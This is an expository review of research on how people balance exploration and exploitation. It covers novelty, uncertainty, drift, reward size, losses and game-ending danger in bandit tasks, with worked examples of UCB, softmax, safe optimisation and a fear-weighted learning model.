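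In *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) separated novelty from uncertainty by making familiar pictures uncertain again. Thirty-two people visited 20 imaginary casinos and made about 20 choices in each. Every slot machine had its own picture and paid either one dollar or nothing. Each casino had three machines that players had seen in earlier casinos and two they had never seen. Players knew that each casino programmed its machines differently, so what they had learned elsewhere no longer applied.

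A player could therefore enter a casino and find a machine they had seen dozens of times but whose chance of paying out they did not know. Suppose they have tried another familiar machine twice in this casino, winning once and losing once. If they began with no expectations, they should estimate a 50 percent chance of winning for both machines, but they are less certain about the first. Neither machine is new, so a preference between them must depend on uncertainty or randomness.

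People tended to avoid the more uncertain of two familiar machines when both seemed about equally good. But they tended to choose a new machine over a familiar one when the two seemed equally good, although they knew nothing about the new machine's payoff. Cockburn and colleagues found both preferences again in a second group of 79 people.

The two preferences also changed in opposite directions during a visit. At the start, about half the players leaned towards uncertain machines and half leaned away. As the end approached, players became more reluctant to try uncertain machines, as we would expect if they valued information for its future use. New machines became more attractive, even though players had less time to benefit from finding a good one.

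Cockburn and colleagues explain the attraction of new machines as an inflated first estimate of how often they pay out. A player might expect a familiar but untried machine to pay out half the time and a brand-new one 60 percent of the time. The player then chooses the new machine because it seems more likely to pay out, without considering how useful the information would be later. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* had reached a similar conclusion, since its best-fitting model gave new pictures a higher starting value than familiar ones.

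In Cockburn and colleagues' model, novelty also makes people less sensitive to uncertainty, so they penalize a new machine much less than an equally uncertain familiar one. This could help explain why new machines became more appealing late in a visit, when people's dislike of uncertainty was growing.

The two preferences develop differently with age. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave 122 people aged 8 to 27 a version of the task that replaced the casinos with territories where creatures hid gold coins. The table shows what participants chose when the two hiding places seemed about equally good.

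| Age group | Chose the newer option | Chose the more uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| Adolescents | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults | 58.3% | 41.9% |

All three groups liked new hiding places about equally, but only the adults clearly avoided uncertain ones. Children took longer to choose an uncertain option, so they had noticed the uncertainty, but it didn't affect which option they chose.

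This result is hard to explain if people avoid uncertainty because their mental capacity is limited, since adults generally have better memories than children and should have less need to avoid it. The adults in this study were also guided more strongly by expected value, so their avoidance may have had more to do with earning coins on the current trial. That motive was absent from Abir and colleagues' card task, so avoidance in the two tasks may have different causes.

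### Exploring what is merely unpredictable

An attraction to novelty can keep people exploring after they have stopped learning anything useful. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, studied this with a maze of 61 images. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three discs below the current image. Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. They had seen the goal images beforehand but did not know how the images in the maze were connected.

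Six images formed a path to a goal. From the fourth image on the path, one disc led to a random image in a group of fifty. Inside this group, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image in the group. The group contained no goal and no order to discover.

The researchers also made two of the three goals practically impossible to reach, so each participant kept finding the same one. Some participants always found the 2-franc goal and had good reason to search for a better one. Others always found the 4-franc goal and had nothing to gain from searching.

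The design separates three motives that would produce similar behaviour in a simpler maze. A participant who seeks information wants to learn where each disc leads, and should lose interest in the random group once it is clear that its discs lead to random images. A participant who seeks surprise should keep returning to that group, because the next image is always unpredictable. A participant who seeks novelty should also keep returning, because with fifty images there are always some they have rarely seen.

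The analysis included 57 of the 63 participants. They spent more time among the random images in the second half of their first search than in the first half. After finding a goal, participants with the 2-franc goal explored the random images more than the others, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some participants with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random images, although they knew that no goal was worth more.

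When asked to draw a map of the maze afterwards, all three groups did much better than chance, and 30 of the 57 people correctly drew the whole path, so the participants were not simply lost.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of participants' choices that differed only in what was treated as rewarding besides money: novelty, information, surprise or nothing. Novelty-seeking best explained most participants' choices, followed by information-seeking. Novelty-seeking also fitted best among participants who already had the 4-franc goal. This suggests that participants weren't seeking novelty only to find a better goal, though rarely seen images were a sensible place for those with the 2-franc goal to look for one.

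The models are complicated, with about 30 adjustable values, and the 4-franc group had only 17 people. Modirshanechi and colleagues present the winning model as a summary of behaviour that may not match what people were thinking. The experiment also didn't charge participants for taking longer, so only their own impatience discouraged it. People might leave the random images sooner if every click cost them money.

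### What an ideal learner would do

People can be uncertain about an option because its average payoff drifts, as when a restaurant changes its staff over the years, or because individual payouts vary widely around a stable average. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) shows that an ideal learner should explore an option more when its average drifts and less when its payouts are noisy.

Let v be the variance of the drift from one trial to the next, and s the variance of single payouts around the current average. When the player leaves an option alone, the squared uncertainty σ² grows by v on every trial. When the player pulls it, the estimate moves a fraction k of the way towards the payout, as in the task with safe and risky arms, except that k now includes the drift:

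k = (σ² + v) / (σ² + v + s)

The typical size of the change the player can expect from the next pull is (σ² + v) / √(σ² + v + s). The table compares four options whose averages the player currently knows equally well (σ is 4 points for each).

| Drift per trial | Noise in single payouts | Typical change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | 3.2 points |
| None | 20 points | 0.8 points |
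| 3 points | 3 points | 4.3 points |
| 3 points | 20 points | 1.2 points |

A pull is useful only if it might change what the player does next. In the second row, a single payout gives so little information about the average that the estimate hardly changes. UCB would give the first two options the same bonus because they have the same σ, even though a pull of the first is far more informative.

Piray proves the general result by extending the Gittins index to options that drift. The index is still the estimated value plus a bonus, and the bonus never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases. Noise cannot raise the bonus because a player who sees clean payouts could add random noise to them and then follow whatever strategy a player with noisy payouts would use, so clean payouts must be worth at least as much.

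Drift increases the bonus because it restores uncertainty that the next payout can reduce. The player can stay if the news is good and leave if it is bad, so a wider range of possible news makes the option more valuable.

Choosing the highest index is guaranteed to be optimal only if options stop drifting while the player isn't choosing them, which is rarely true outside theory. The effect of noise also holds only if σ stays the same. In practice, noisy payouts usually leave the player with a larger σ, which raises the bonus again. In Piray's simulations, this second effect had more influence on how often players explored.

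Even so, ignoring the source of uncertainty can reduce reward. Piray simulated games with four options whose rewards drifted and measured how much less reward each rule earned than always choosing the best option.

| Rule | Options differ in noise | Options differ in drift |
|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| UCB | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Piray's rule | 74.0 | 103.3 |

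When the options differed in drift, any of these forms of exploration was much better than none. When they differed in noise, UCB and Thompson sampling did worse than never exploring, because they too often chose options they could learn little from.

Piray knows of no experiment that has tested these predictions in people, and the existing evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues' players chose more variably when average payouts began to change, which fits the prediction about drift, but their exploration was random rather than directed. In the comparison of three bandit tasks, people on average avoided uncertain options in the restless bandit, even though drifting payouts should have made those options more worth checking.

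There is some evidence that people don't avoid noisy payouts as they should under the theory. In one version of Wu and colleagues' task, all four options had the same average payoff and differed only in how widely their payouts varied. With unlimited time, people favoured the most variable option. They may have enjoyed the gamble or responded to the larger σ that results from noisy payouts. Under time pressure they chose it less often, although time pressure doesn't make noisy payouts less informative.

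## Do larger rewards and possible losses change how people explore?

A bad choice in a bandit task usually loses the player only a few points, so people might explore differently when more depends on their choices. Researchers use the word "stakes" for three changes that can have different effects: offering larger prizes for the same choices, taking points away instead of awarding them, and introducing harm that players can't recover from, such as an outcome that ends the game. Larger prizes and ordinary losses needn't change the best way to explore, but irreparable harm changes the problem because a player who is out of the game can't use what they have learned.

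### What the formulas predict

If every payout in the running example were five times as large, the estimated values of arms A and B would rise from 60 and 55 points to 300 and 275, and their uncertainties from 2 and 8 to 10 and 40. UCB with w = 1 would still pick B, with a score of 315 to A's 310, and Thompson sampling would still pick B 27 percent of the time. By these estimates, trying B gives up 25 points instead of 5, but the gain from finding out that B is better is also five times as large.

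With softmax, if the temperature stays at 5, B's share falls from 27 percent to less than 1 percent because the gap between the arms is now 25 points instead of 5. A player who followed this rule would almost stop exploring when the prizes grew.

Taking 100 points off every payout turns the gains into losses but leaves the gap and the uncertainties unchanged. If the player's starting expectations also fall by 100 points, all five rules make the same choices as before. So if people explore differently when they face losses, either their expectations are different or losses affect them in a way these formulas leave out.

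### Larger prizes

In *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration*, Shimomura and Morita (2024) adapted Cockburn and colleagues' casino task, which separates novelty from uncertainty. They recruited 200 people online in Japan and analysed the choices of 198. Before collecting the data, they registered their predictions that larger prizes would make people choose less randomly and draw them more towards uncertain options.

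Each person played 30 blocks of 20 choices. A winning choice earned a coin, which bought a spin on a bonus machine. The bonus averaged 100 points in half of the blocks and 20 in the other half, and the researchers told participants both averages in advance. They varied the size of the prize rather than the chance of winning because people who win more often may also feel more in control, which could itself affect exploration.

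Consistent with the first prediction, players chose less randomly when the prize was larger. In the best-fitting model, the inverse temperature, which is higher when choices are less random, averaged 5.34 and was 0.63 higher with the larger prize. At these values, a player who thinks that two familiar, equally uncertain machines win 65 and 35 percent of the time would pick the better one about 85 percent of the time for the larger prize and 82 percent for the smaller one.

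Prizes five times as large would have made a softmax player with a fixed temperature in points five times as sensitive to the difference between the machines, but the participants became only about an eighth more sensitive. They seem to have judged the machines mainly relative to the size of the prizes in the current block.

People also forgot less when the prize was larger. In the model, the influence of a past outcome fades by a fixed proportion on each trial, about 9 percent with the larger prize and 11 percent with the smaller one. After ten trials, an outcome would keep 39 percent of its influence with the larger prize and 31 percent with the smaller one.

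The second prediction failed. People avoided uncertain machines in both kinds of block, and the size of the prize didn't reliably change how strongly they avoided them. An ideal learner wouldn't have followed this prediction either, since larger prizes raise both the value of a discovery and what a player gives up by searching. Participants also had little to gain from changing, because players in Shimomura and Morita's simulations did best when they were nearly indifferent to uncertainty at the start of a block, as the participants already were.

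The result for random exploration has limits too, because the task had no equivalent of the one-choice game in the Horizon Task. The noise may have fallen because people made fewer careless mistakes rather than because they explored less. The model also has no term for learning noise, so more precise learning could look like less random choice. Shimomura and Morita suggest that larger prizes encourage people to use their working memory, or strengthen dopamine responses to surprising rewards, which would affect choices in the same way as lowering the temperature. However, people later recognised pictures from both kinds of block equally well, so they were probably still paying attention when the prize was small.

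With the larger prize, people picked the better-looking machine slightly more often (a median of 181 times out of 300, compared with 176), but they won no more coins. The stakes were also small. The researchers told participants that the bonus depended on performance but paid everyone the same 646 yen (about $4.40), or less than a cent per choice.

### When every option pays more

Rewards can also grow because every option gives more points, with the same differences between options. In *Learning the value of information and reward over time* (Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues, 2017), 21 people chose among three decks of cards, with averages centred on 50 points in some games and 30 in others. In half of the games, players' instructed choices were four from one deck, two from another and none from the third.

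When the decks were equally good on average, players chose the unseen deck first 80 percent of the time in the poorer games and 56 percent in the richer ones. In games where they had seen all the decks equally often, they passed over the best-looking deck 19 percent of the time in the poorer games and 33 percent in the richer ones. Richer games therefore seemed to reduce directed exploration and increase random exploration. The increase in random exploration is the opposite of what Shimomura and Morita found with larger prizes.

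Players' expectations could explain why they chose the unseen deck less in richer games. After many games, a player might expect an unseen deck to give about 40 points. It would then look better than decks that have been giving 30 and worse than decks that have been giving 50, even to someone with no interest in information. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues compared two models, and the one based only on reward also predicted this drop, although it underestimated how often people chose the unseen deck.

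The rise in random choices is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that switching between decks seemed less worthwhile in the poorer games. But 60 points were worth only one euro cent, so the difference between a rich deck and a poor one was a third of a cent per choice.

### Why people switch more when they can lose

*How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) reanalysed the choices of 198 people from a contest for predicting behaviour. Each person faced 12 problems, choosing 100 times in each between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one with either a higher or a lower payoff. Four problems involved only gains, four only losses, and four both.

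The researchers counted switching between options as exploration. Sixty-three percent of people switched more in the loss problems, and 35 percent switched more in the gain problems. The difference was small on any single trial and was clearest early on. Earlier research had found a similar pattern. When people could sample the options for free before making one choice that counted, they sampled about 25 percent more if they faced losses.

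Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, does not seem to explain the extra switching in the loss problems. People who switched more in those problems were no more likely to avoid the risky option when a problem mixed gains and losses, and models with loss aversion failed to reproduce the extra switching.

A simpler rule, called win-stay, lose-shift, fitted the choices much better. A player who follows it repeats a choice if the payout is at least as good as the previous one and switches if it is worse. People followed the rule only loosely. In the fitted model, they initially switched 63 percent of the time after a worse payout and 42 percent of the time otherwise. But the rule only compares payouts with each other, and each person's settings were the same for gains and losses. It can therefore produce more switching in the loss problems only through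 the sequence of payouts people received, and it does not explain why losses themselves would matter.

Lejarraga and Hertwig offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may search until they find an option that is good enough, meaning it reaches their aspiration level. If every option loses money, none may seem good enough, so people keep looking. Or people may follow the minimax rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To do that, they first have to find out how bad each option can be, so they have to keep checking for rare, large losses, while someone with an aspiration level can stop at the first acceptable option.

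### Liking uncertainty without seeking information

People switch between options more both when they seek information and when they choose more randomly, so switching alone doesn't show which kind of exploration has increased. The Horizon Task can distinguish the two. In one version, 39 people each played 160 games in which they gained points and 160 in which every choice lost them points. The main analysis included the 34 who did better than chance.

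The information bonus and decision noise both rose with the horizon, by similar amounts for gains and losses. But people chose the less-sampled machine more often when they faced losses, even with only one choice left. This extra preference didn't reliably grow when six choices remained, so it looks like a liking for uncertainty rather than directed exploration. With only 34 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in directed exploration.

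Prospect theory, an influential account of how people judge gains and losses, predicts that people prefer uncertainty when they face losses. It assumes that each further point lost hurts a little less than the one before, which makes a gamble more attractive than a sure loss. This effect should be weaker for large losses than for small ones, but the players favoured the less-sampled machine more when the machines lost around 60 points than when they lost around 40.

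Starting expectations explain this better. Suppose a player expects a machine to pay 30 points in gain games and to lose 30 in loss games, with an uncertainty of 10 points, and that payouts vary by 8 points. The learning formula from the task with safe and risky arms then gives these estimates for two machines with the same average so far.

| Average payout so far | Estimate after one pull | Estimate after three pulls |
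|---|---|---|
| +60 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| +40 | 36.1 | 38.2 |
| −40 | −36.1 | −38.2 |
| −60 | −48.3 | −54.7 |

The less a player has seen of a machine, the closer their estimate of its value stays to what they expected at the start. If players expect smaller gains and losses than they actually get, the less-sampled machine looks worse in gain games and better in loss games, and more so at 60 points than at 40. Choices in loss games clearly matched this pattern, while the evidence from gain games was weaker but in the same direction. On this account, people facing losses may simply expect to lose less on the machine they know less about.

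### When the same option brings rewards and punishments

In *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 159 people to study how people choose when the same option can bring gains on some days and losses on others. Participants chose between two unfamiliar symbols at a time. With some pairs they could win money, and with others they could lose money or, in two of the experiments, receive a painful shock. The researchers first adjusted the punishments for each person so that avoiding one mattered about as much as winning the reward.

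A choice counted as exploration if the person picked the symbol with the lower value in a model of their learning. By this measure, people explored more when learning to avoid punishments than when learning to win rewards. In the first two experiments, they still picked the symbol that was actually better about equally often in both cases.

Some symbols appeared in both a reward pair and a punishment pair. Symbol B, for example, was paired with A when people chose for rewards and with C when they chose to avoid punishments. In the pair with C, B brought a punishment 25 percent of the time and C about 69 percent. People learned the reward pair less well than a comparison pair linked to milder punishments, and they explored more when choosing between its symbols. They did worse on the reward pair in both experiments, although B was the worse choice for rewards in the first and the better choice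 in the second. A tendency to avoid B can't explain both results, because it would have helped people in the first experiment and hurt them in the second.

The third experiment varied the amounts, and both effects were larger when people could win or lose about 25 New Taiwan dollars (less than one US dollar) than when they could win or lose about 1. People who were more loss-averse in a separate gambling task showed a larger rise in exploration (correlation 0.38), but not a larger drop in accuracy. In the fourth experiment, both effects appeared with the larger amount after people took a placebo, but not after they took amisulpride, the dopamine blocker that had no clear effect in Dubois and colleagues' apple-picking task.

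It is doubtful whether these extra choices were directed or random exploration. The temperature did not reliably differ between the conditions, and the model had no information bonus. The best-fitting version included a separate influence from punishments in the linked pair, so people may have been struggling with conflicting memories. The last two experiments excluded many participants for doing worse than chance (15 of 42 and 24 of 96), so their results may not hold for people who find the task difficult.

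### What "more cautious" could mean

Larger prizes made Shimomura and Morita's participants choose the best-looking machine more consistently, but did not make them avoid uncertain machines more strongly. In the Horizon Task, losses made people choose the less-known machine more often, with no noticeable change in how consistent their choices were. Calling either change "more cautious" would be ambiguous, because a cautious person might choose the best-looking option more consistently, stay with what they know, or gather more information before settling on anything. The last two lead to opposite next choices.

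Timing also matters, because an important event can encourage people to explore beforehand but discourage them from exploring when it arrives. A cook planning an important dinner might try a new recipe on the family first, when a failure would do little harm and the lesson would be useful later. On the night itself, the cook has good reason to serve a dish that has worked before. Most bandit tasks can't show this difference, because the prizes stay the same size throughout a game.

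### The limits of laboratory stakes

Exploring doesn't earn more points in the Horizon Task, so paying more per point won't give people a reason to explore. But in the restless bandit, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* found that more directed exploration raised earnings considerably. A test of large prizes would therefore be more informative in a task like the restless bandit.

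Losses in these experiments are usually mild too. The people who lost points in the Horizon Task still received $12 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3. They risked only the bonus, which may feel different from risking their own money.

Researchers can offer much larger sums where incomes are lower. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, in experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students took 40 percent longer to respond, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The tasks tested for errors in reasoning, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and did not involve exploration.

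In a bandit task, extra time might make choices less random if people used it to wait for more evidence. It would help less if they couldn't work out the value of information however long they thought. No experiment seems to have varied real pay on this scale while measuring both directed and random exploration.

### Decisions with large sums at stake

Business records provide some evidence about larger stakes, although they describe organisations rather than individuals. *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms* (Covert, 2015) studied 82 oil companies that fracked 4,408 wells in North Dakota between 2005 and 2012. Each company had to learn how much sand and water to pump into a well. Using the best design for each well would have raised the average profit per well from about $8 million to about $16 million.

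The companies nevertheless avoided experiments. They preferred designs with less uncertain profits, and would give up between 34 and 63 cents of expected profit to reduce its standard deviation by one dollar. In the UCB formula, this corresponds roughly to a negative w, between −0.34 and −0.63. Their choices still improved, earning about 20 percent of the possible profit in the early years and about 60 percent in 2012. Companies could also study their competitors' wells once the state published the data, which gave each company a reason to let others take the risks. But most made limited use of the data because they gave their own results more weight.

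Publicly funded laboratories behaved very differently. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) analysed nearly a million experimental trials from a $1.3 billion US programme to determine protein structures. The laboratories chose which of more than 300,000 proteins to work on, and 98 percent of trials failed. A version of UCB with a positive exploration bonus described their decisions better than greedy choice, Thompson sampling or the Gittins index.

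Although the programme was expensive, each trial cost only roughly $1,300 on average (the whole budget divided by the number of trials), whereas a single well cost about $9 million. The amount at risk in one choice may therefore matter more than the total amount at stake. The comparison can't establish this, because the laboratories also had different goals from the oil companies and many more chances to use what they learned.

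Fishing crews risk part of their income whenever they try unfamiliar waters. *Disturbance modifies payoffs in the explore-exploit trade-off* compared exploration and revenue across 2,494 commercial fishing trips. In normal conditions, boats that explored more did no better than the others. But when a major disturbance closed the most heavily used fishing grounds, the boats that explored more lost less revenue and were more likely to keep fishing. More skilled crews may also have explored more, so exploration may not explain the whole advantage. If knowing other grounds helped, though, a crew worried about its future income would have had a good reason to explore before the closure.

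## How do people explore when a mistake can end the game or hurt?

Lin and colleagues found that people tend to explore more when they face ordinary losses. An outcome that ends the game is more serious because the player also loses every later choice.

In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a bandit task in which a bad choice could end the round. In their first experiment, players chose among 21 positions on a slider, up to ten times per round. A payout below a red line ended the round, and the player lost that payout. Each round began with an example payout from one position that was above the line.

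Neighbouring positions had similar average payoffs, so players could judge an untried position from the payouts next to it and work outwards from positions they already knew. In an ordinary bandit task, players can find out whether an arm is dangerous only by pulling it.

### The safe-optimisation algorithm

Schulz and colleagues compared people's choices with an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015 for finding good options without trying dangerous ones. The algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses the payoffs seen so far to give every position an estimated payoff Q and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small near positions already tried and grows with distance from them.

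The algorithm then calculates a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each position:

lower bound = Q − 3σ

upper bound = Q + 3σ

The safe set contains every option whose lower bound is at or above the threshold. The table shows four example options with a threshold of 50.

| Option | Estimated value | σ | Lower bound | Upper bound | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 3 | 51 | 69 | Yes |
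| D | 75 | 10 | 45 | 105 | No |
| E | 66 | 2 | 60 | 72 | Yes |
| F | 55 | 1 | 52 | 58 | Yes |

UCB with w = 1 would choose D, which scores 85, compared with 68 for E. The safe-optimisation algorithm rules D out because its lower bound is 45. It allows C, whose lower bound is 51, even though C's estimated value is 15 points lower than D's.

The algorithm searches the safe set for maximisers, the options that could still be the best. Option E has the highest lower bound, at 60. C and E are both maximisers, but F is not, because it can't plausibly reach 60.

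The algorithm also looks for expanders, which are safe options that might show other options to be safe. Suppose C and D are neighbours, and the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.4, so if C turns out better than expected, D probably will too. If C paid 69 and each option always paid the same amount, D's estimated value would rise to 87 and its σ would fall to about 9.2. C is an expander because D's lower bound would then be about 59.5, high enough for D to join the safe set.

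The algorithm picks the maximiser or expander with the largest σ. In this example it picks C, although E has a higher estimated value. It explores in a directed way, but only inside the safe set.

The limit of three standard deviations is strict enough to exclude D, which has about a 99.4 percent chance of an average above 50 and would have been allowed under a limit of two. A player who only wanted points should try D. Choosing E ten times would earn about 660 points, so a 0.6 percent chance of ending the round loses about 4 points on average, while D earns about 9 points more than E on the first choice alone. The strict limit makes sense when failure is unacceptable, but in this game a player who failed lost a limited number of points, and on the last choice of a round lost only the points from that choice.

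### How people searched near a threshold

Sixty-one people played nine rounds each with the slider. They scored higher and lasted longer than they would have by choosing at random, and they improved during a round. In the second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 121 squares for ten rounds, with a threshold of 50 in five rounds and none in the other five.

Schulz and colleagues estimated how much being in each set changed the odds that people would choose an option. If an option is in more than one set, the estimated effects multiply.

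| Membership | Slider | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | 2.3 times the odds | 6.4 times |
| Maximisers | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Expanders | 0.6 times | 1.1 times |

People preferred safe options and options that might be the best, but they had little interest in expanders and tended to avoid them on the slider. Every expander is in the safe set, so danger alone can't explain this. People passed up information they could have collected safely, perhaps because they thought a round of at most ten choices left little time to use it.

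*Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis of these experiments, described people's choices as a short series of checks. On the slider, people seemed to consider only positions with at least a 99 percent chance of being above the threshold. Among those, they chose positions with at least a 5 percent chance of beating the best one so far. On the grid, which was harder, a single safety check described their choices best.

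The later analysis also compared four rules for predicting individual choices. When there was a threshold, the most successful rule scored each option by its probability of being safe:

P(safe) = Φ( (Q − threshold) / σ )

This rule did better than one that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every option's value, which would amount to a negative information bonus. The better rule still allows options with a large σ if their estimated values are far enough above the threshold to be safe. People seem to have avoided uncertainty mainly when it could have taken them below the threshold.

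Players did not score differently or make smaller moves when the game was more dangerous. The share of slider positions below the threshold ranged from 55 to 80 percent across six groups. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people may become equally cautious as soon as there is any threshold, but with only about ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The grid gives a better comparison because the same people played with and without a threshold. They chose from the safe set more often with the threshold. According to the fitted model, they generalised from one square to its neighbours in about the same way. The distance between successive choices also stayed about the same. Danger therefore seems to have changed how people used their knowledge of the grid more than how they learned about it.

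People's choices also looked less random in the dangerous rounds, with a median softmax temperature of 0.11, compared with 0.27 in the rounds without a threshold. But these estimates come from the model in which players want to be safe. Safety had no value in the rounds without a threshold, so some of the extra noise there could come from the model fitting poorly rather than from random exploration.

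Surprisingly, people scored higher in the dangerous rounds than in rounds with no threshold, where they gave up points by exploring more widely at first. But part of the difference may come from how the scores were calculated. According to the 2016 analysis, a round with a threshold excludes payouts below 50, so even a player who chose at random would have a higher average.

People would probably respond more strongly to serious danger than they did in these experiments. The bonus for the whole session was at most one dollar, so ending a round early cost only a few cents. Even so, people were cautious and completed full rounds more often than simulated players following the best-fitting rule.

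### A model of fear and reward

Pain raises another problem, because it matters even if the person later earns a large reward. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose that people keep a separate record of pain. Their model has two learning systems. The reward-learning system estimates the value of each action and counts punishments as negative rewards. The fear system learns only how much pain to expect in each place. It is Pavlovian, meaning that it triggers withdrawal automatically, whether or not withdrawing is useful.

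At each step, the model combines the two systems:

score of withdrawing = (1 − ω)·Q(withdraw) + ω·F

score of any other action = (1 − ω)·Q(action)

Q is the value from the reward-learning system, F is the expected pain, and ω (omega) is the weight on fear. The model then applies softmax to the scores.

The weight, ω, depends on recent surprise. After each outcome, the model computes how far the result was from the reward-learning system's prediction, whether better or worse. It keeps a running average of these differences and multiplies it by a constant to get ω, which is capped at 1. In a new environment most outcomes are surprising, so fear has a large influence. As outcomes become more predictable, the reward-learning system becomes the main influence.

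Suppose going forward has a value of 0.6, withdrawing has a value of 0.2, and the expected pain is 0.5. With a constant of 6.5, as in the main simulation, the scores change with average surprise as follows.

| Average surprise | Weight on fear | Score of going forward | Score of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Both rows have the same values and expected pain, but the model favours withdrawing in the first and going forward in the second.

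Mahajan and colleagues tested the model in a simulated grid with a goal worth 1 and painful squares that each gave a penalty of 0.1. They measured safety by total pain over 1,000 attempts and efficiency by total steps. A fixed weight of 0.5 on fear led to less pain but more steps than lower fixed weights did, which is the safety-efficiency trade-off. With a weight of 0.9, the learner did badly on both measures because it kept retreating and took so long to find the goal.

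The flexible weight kept pain almost as low as a fixed weight of 0.5 did, with far fewer steps. However, the researchers had tuned the settings for each environment, so they claim only that some settings improve the trade-off between pain and number of steps.

In this grid, the weight settled at about 0.42 instead of falling to zero. One move in ten went in the wrong direction regardless of what the learner knew, so some outcomes were always surprising. The model can't distinguish surprise due to ignorance from surprise due to chance, so the learner would stay fearful in a familiar but unpredictable place. Unexpectedly good outcomes also increase the learner's fear.

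In the public reviews of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, one reviewer argued that a simpler learner might behave the same way if it gave punishments more weight. Mahajan and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that a separate fear system is necessary. They argue that a separate system is a more plausible account of the brain, because researchers know more about the areas involved in fear than about any area that scales punishments up or down.

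The reviewer also objected that the model is not strictly safe, because a large enough reward can outweigh the fear. In the first row of the table above, raising the value of going forward from 0.6 to 0.8 would make it the preferred action. A safe set, by contrast, excludes any option whose lower bound is below the threshold, however large its possible gain.

Another reviewer questioned how the model comes to withdraw in the right direction. In the grid, the direction is learned by training with the same painful squares before the simulation starts, and in real life that training would itself be dangerous. Mahajan and colleagues treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, which could have given animals the right responses from birth.

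### Testing the model with electric shocks

Mahajan and colleagues then tested whether 28 people wearing virtual-reality headsets would vary how much fear influenced their choices. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. Participants had to touch it or pull their hand back, and the wrong response usually brought a painful electric shock.

For two of the colours, the correct response avoided the shock 80 percent of the time throughout the experiment. For the other two, participants had a 50 percent chance of a shock in the first half whatever they did, but could avoid most shocks in the second half. The researchers expected fear to make participants withdraw when they should have touched the jellyfish, and to slow them down when they did touch it. They expected both effects to be weaker in the second half, when outcomes were more predictable.

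Participants received about 89 shocks on average. Random responses would have led to about 120, and knowing the correct responses from the start would have led to about 66. So participants learned, but the direct measures of their choices and response times showed no statistically significant sign of the predicted fear effects. Mahajan and colleagues consider these measures too noisy, partly because they can't distinguish a withdrawal caused by fear from one made at random or to learn something.

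The researchers supported the model by comparing how well four models predicted people's behaviour. The first included only learning. The second added a general tendency to touch or withdraw, the third added a fixed weight on fear, and the fourth made that weight flexible. The fourth model predicted choices best, and it still did best when the researchers also modelled response times. Most of the improvement over the simplest model came from the general tendency, which for most people was to touch the jellyfish. Making the weight on fear flexible brought the next largest improvement.

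This is weak evidence that people adjust their fear to uncertainty. The outcomes only became more predictable, so practice, tiredness or getting used to the shocks could have produced a similar change. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less predictable in the second half. They recorded skin conductance, which could have given an independent sign of fear, but movement made the recordings too unreliable to use. Participants also had nothing to gain except avoiding pain, so the experiment did not test how people weigh danger against a possible reward.

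### Why avoided options stay avoided

Fear can stop people from finding out that it is no longer justified. Mahajan and colleagues simulated a T-shaped maze with a small reward on the left and, past a painful stretch on the right, a reward ten times as large. Going right was slightly better overall. As they raised the fixed weight on fear, the simulated learner went right less often and learned less about the value of that route. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe this as a general drawback of such methods, which need little computation but give the learner most of its experience in predictable places.

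The same thing can happen without any fear. People who underestimate an option stop choosing it, so they never discover their mistake. Overestimates get corrected because people keep choosing the option. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from a cat that has burned itself on a hot stove and, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*, will not jump even on a cold one.

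Suppose one arm always pays 57 points and a new arm pays 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A greedy player tries the new arm once and returns to it only if it paid at least 57. About 35 percent of players will get less than that and abandon the better arm. Their average estimate of its payout will be about 52. If the new arm instead paid 54 on average, a good first payout would mislead about 35 percent of players, but they would pull the arm again and could discover that it is worse.

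The effect is stronger when payouts vary more. If the standard deviation were 16, about 43 percent of players would abandon the better arm after one pull. These players neither dislike risk nor fear the unknown, but an observer might think they do because they settle on the predictable arm. Denrell and March argue that learning from experience in this way creates a bias against both risky and new options.

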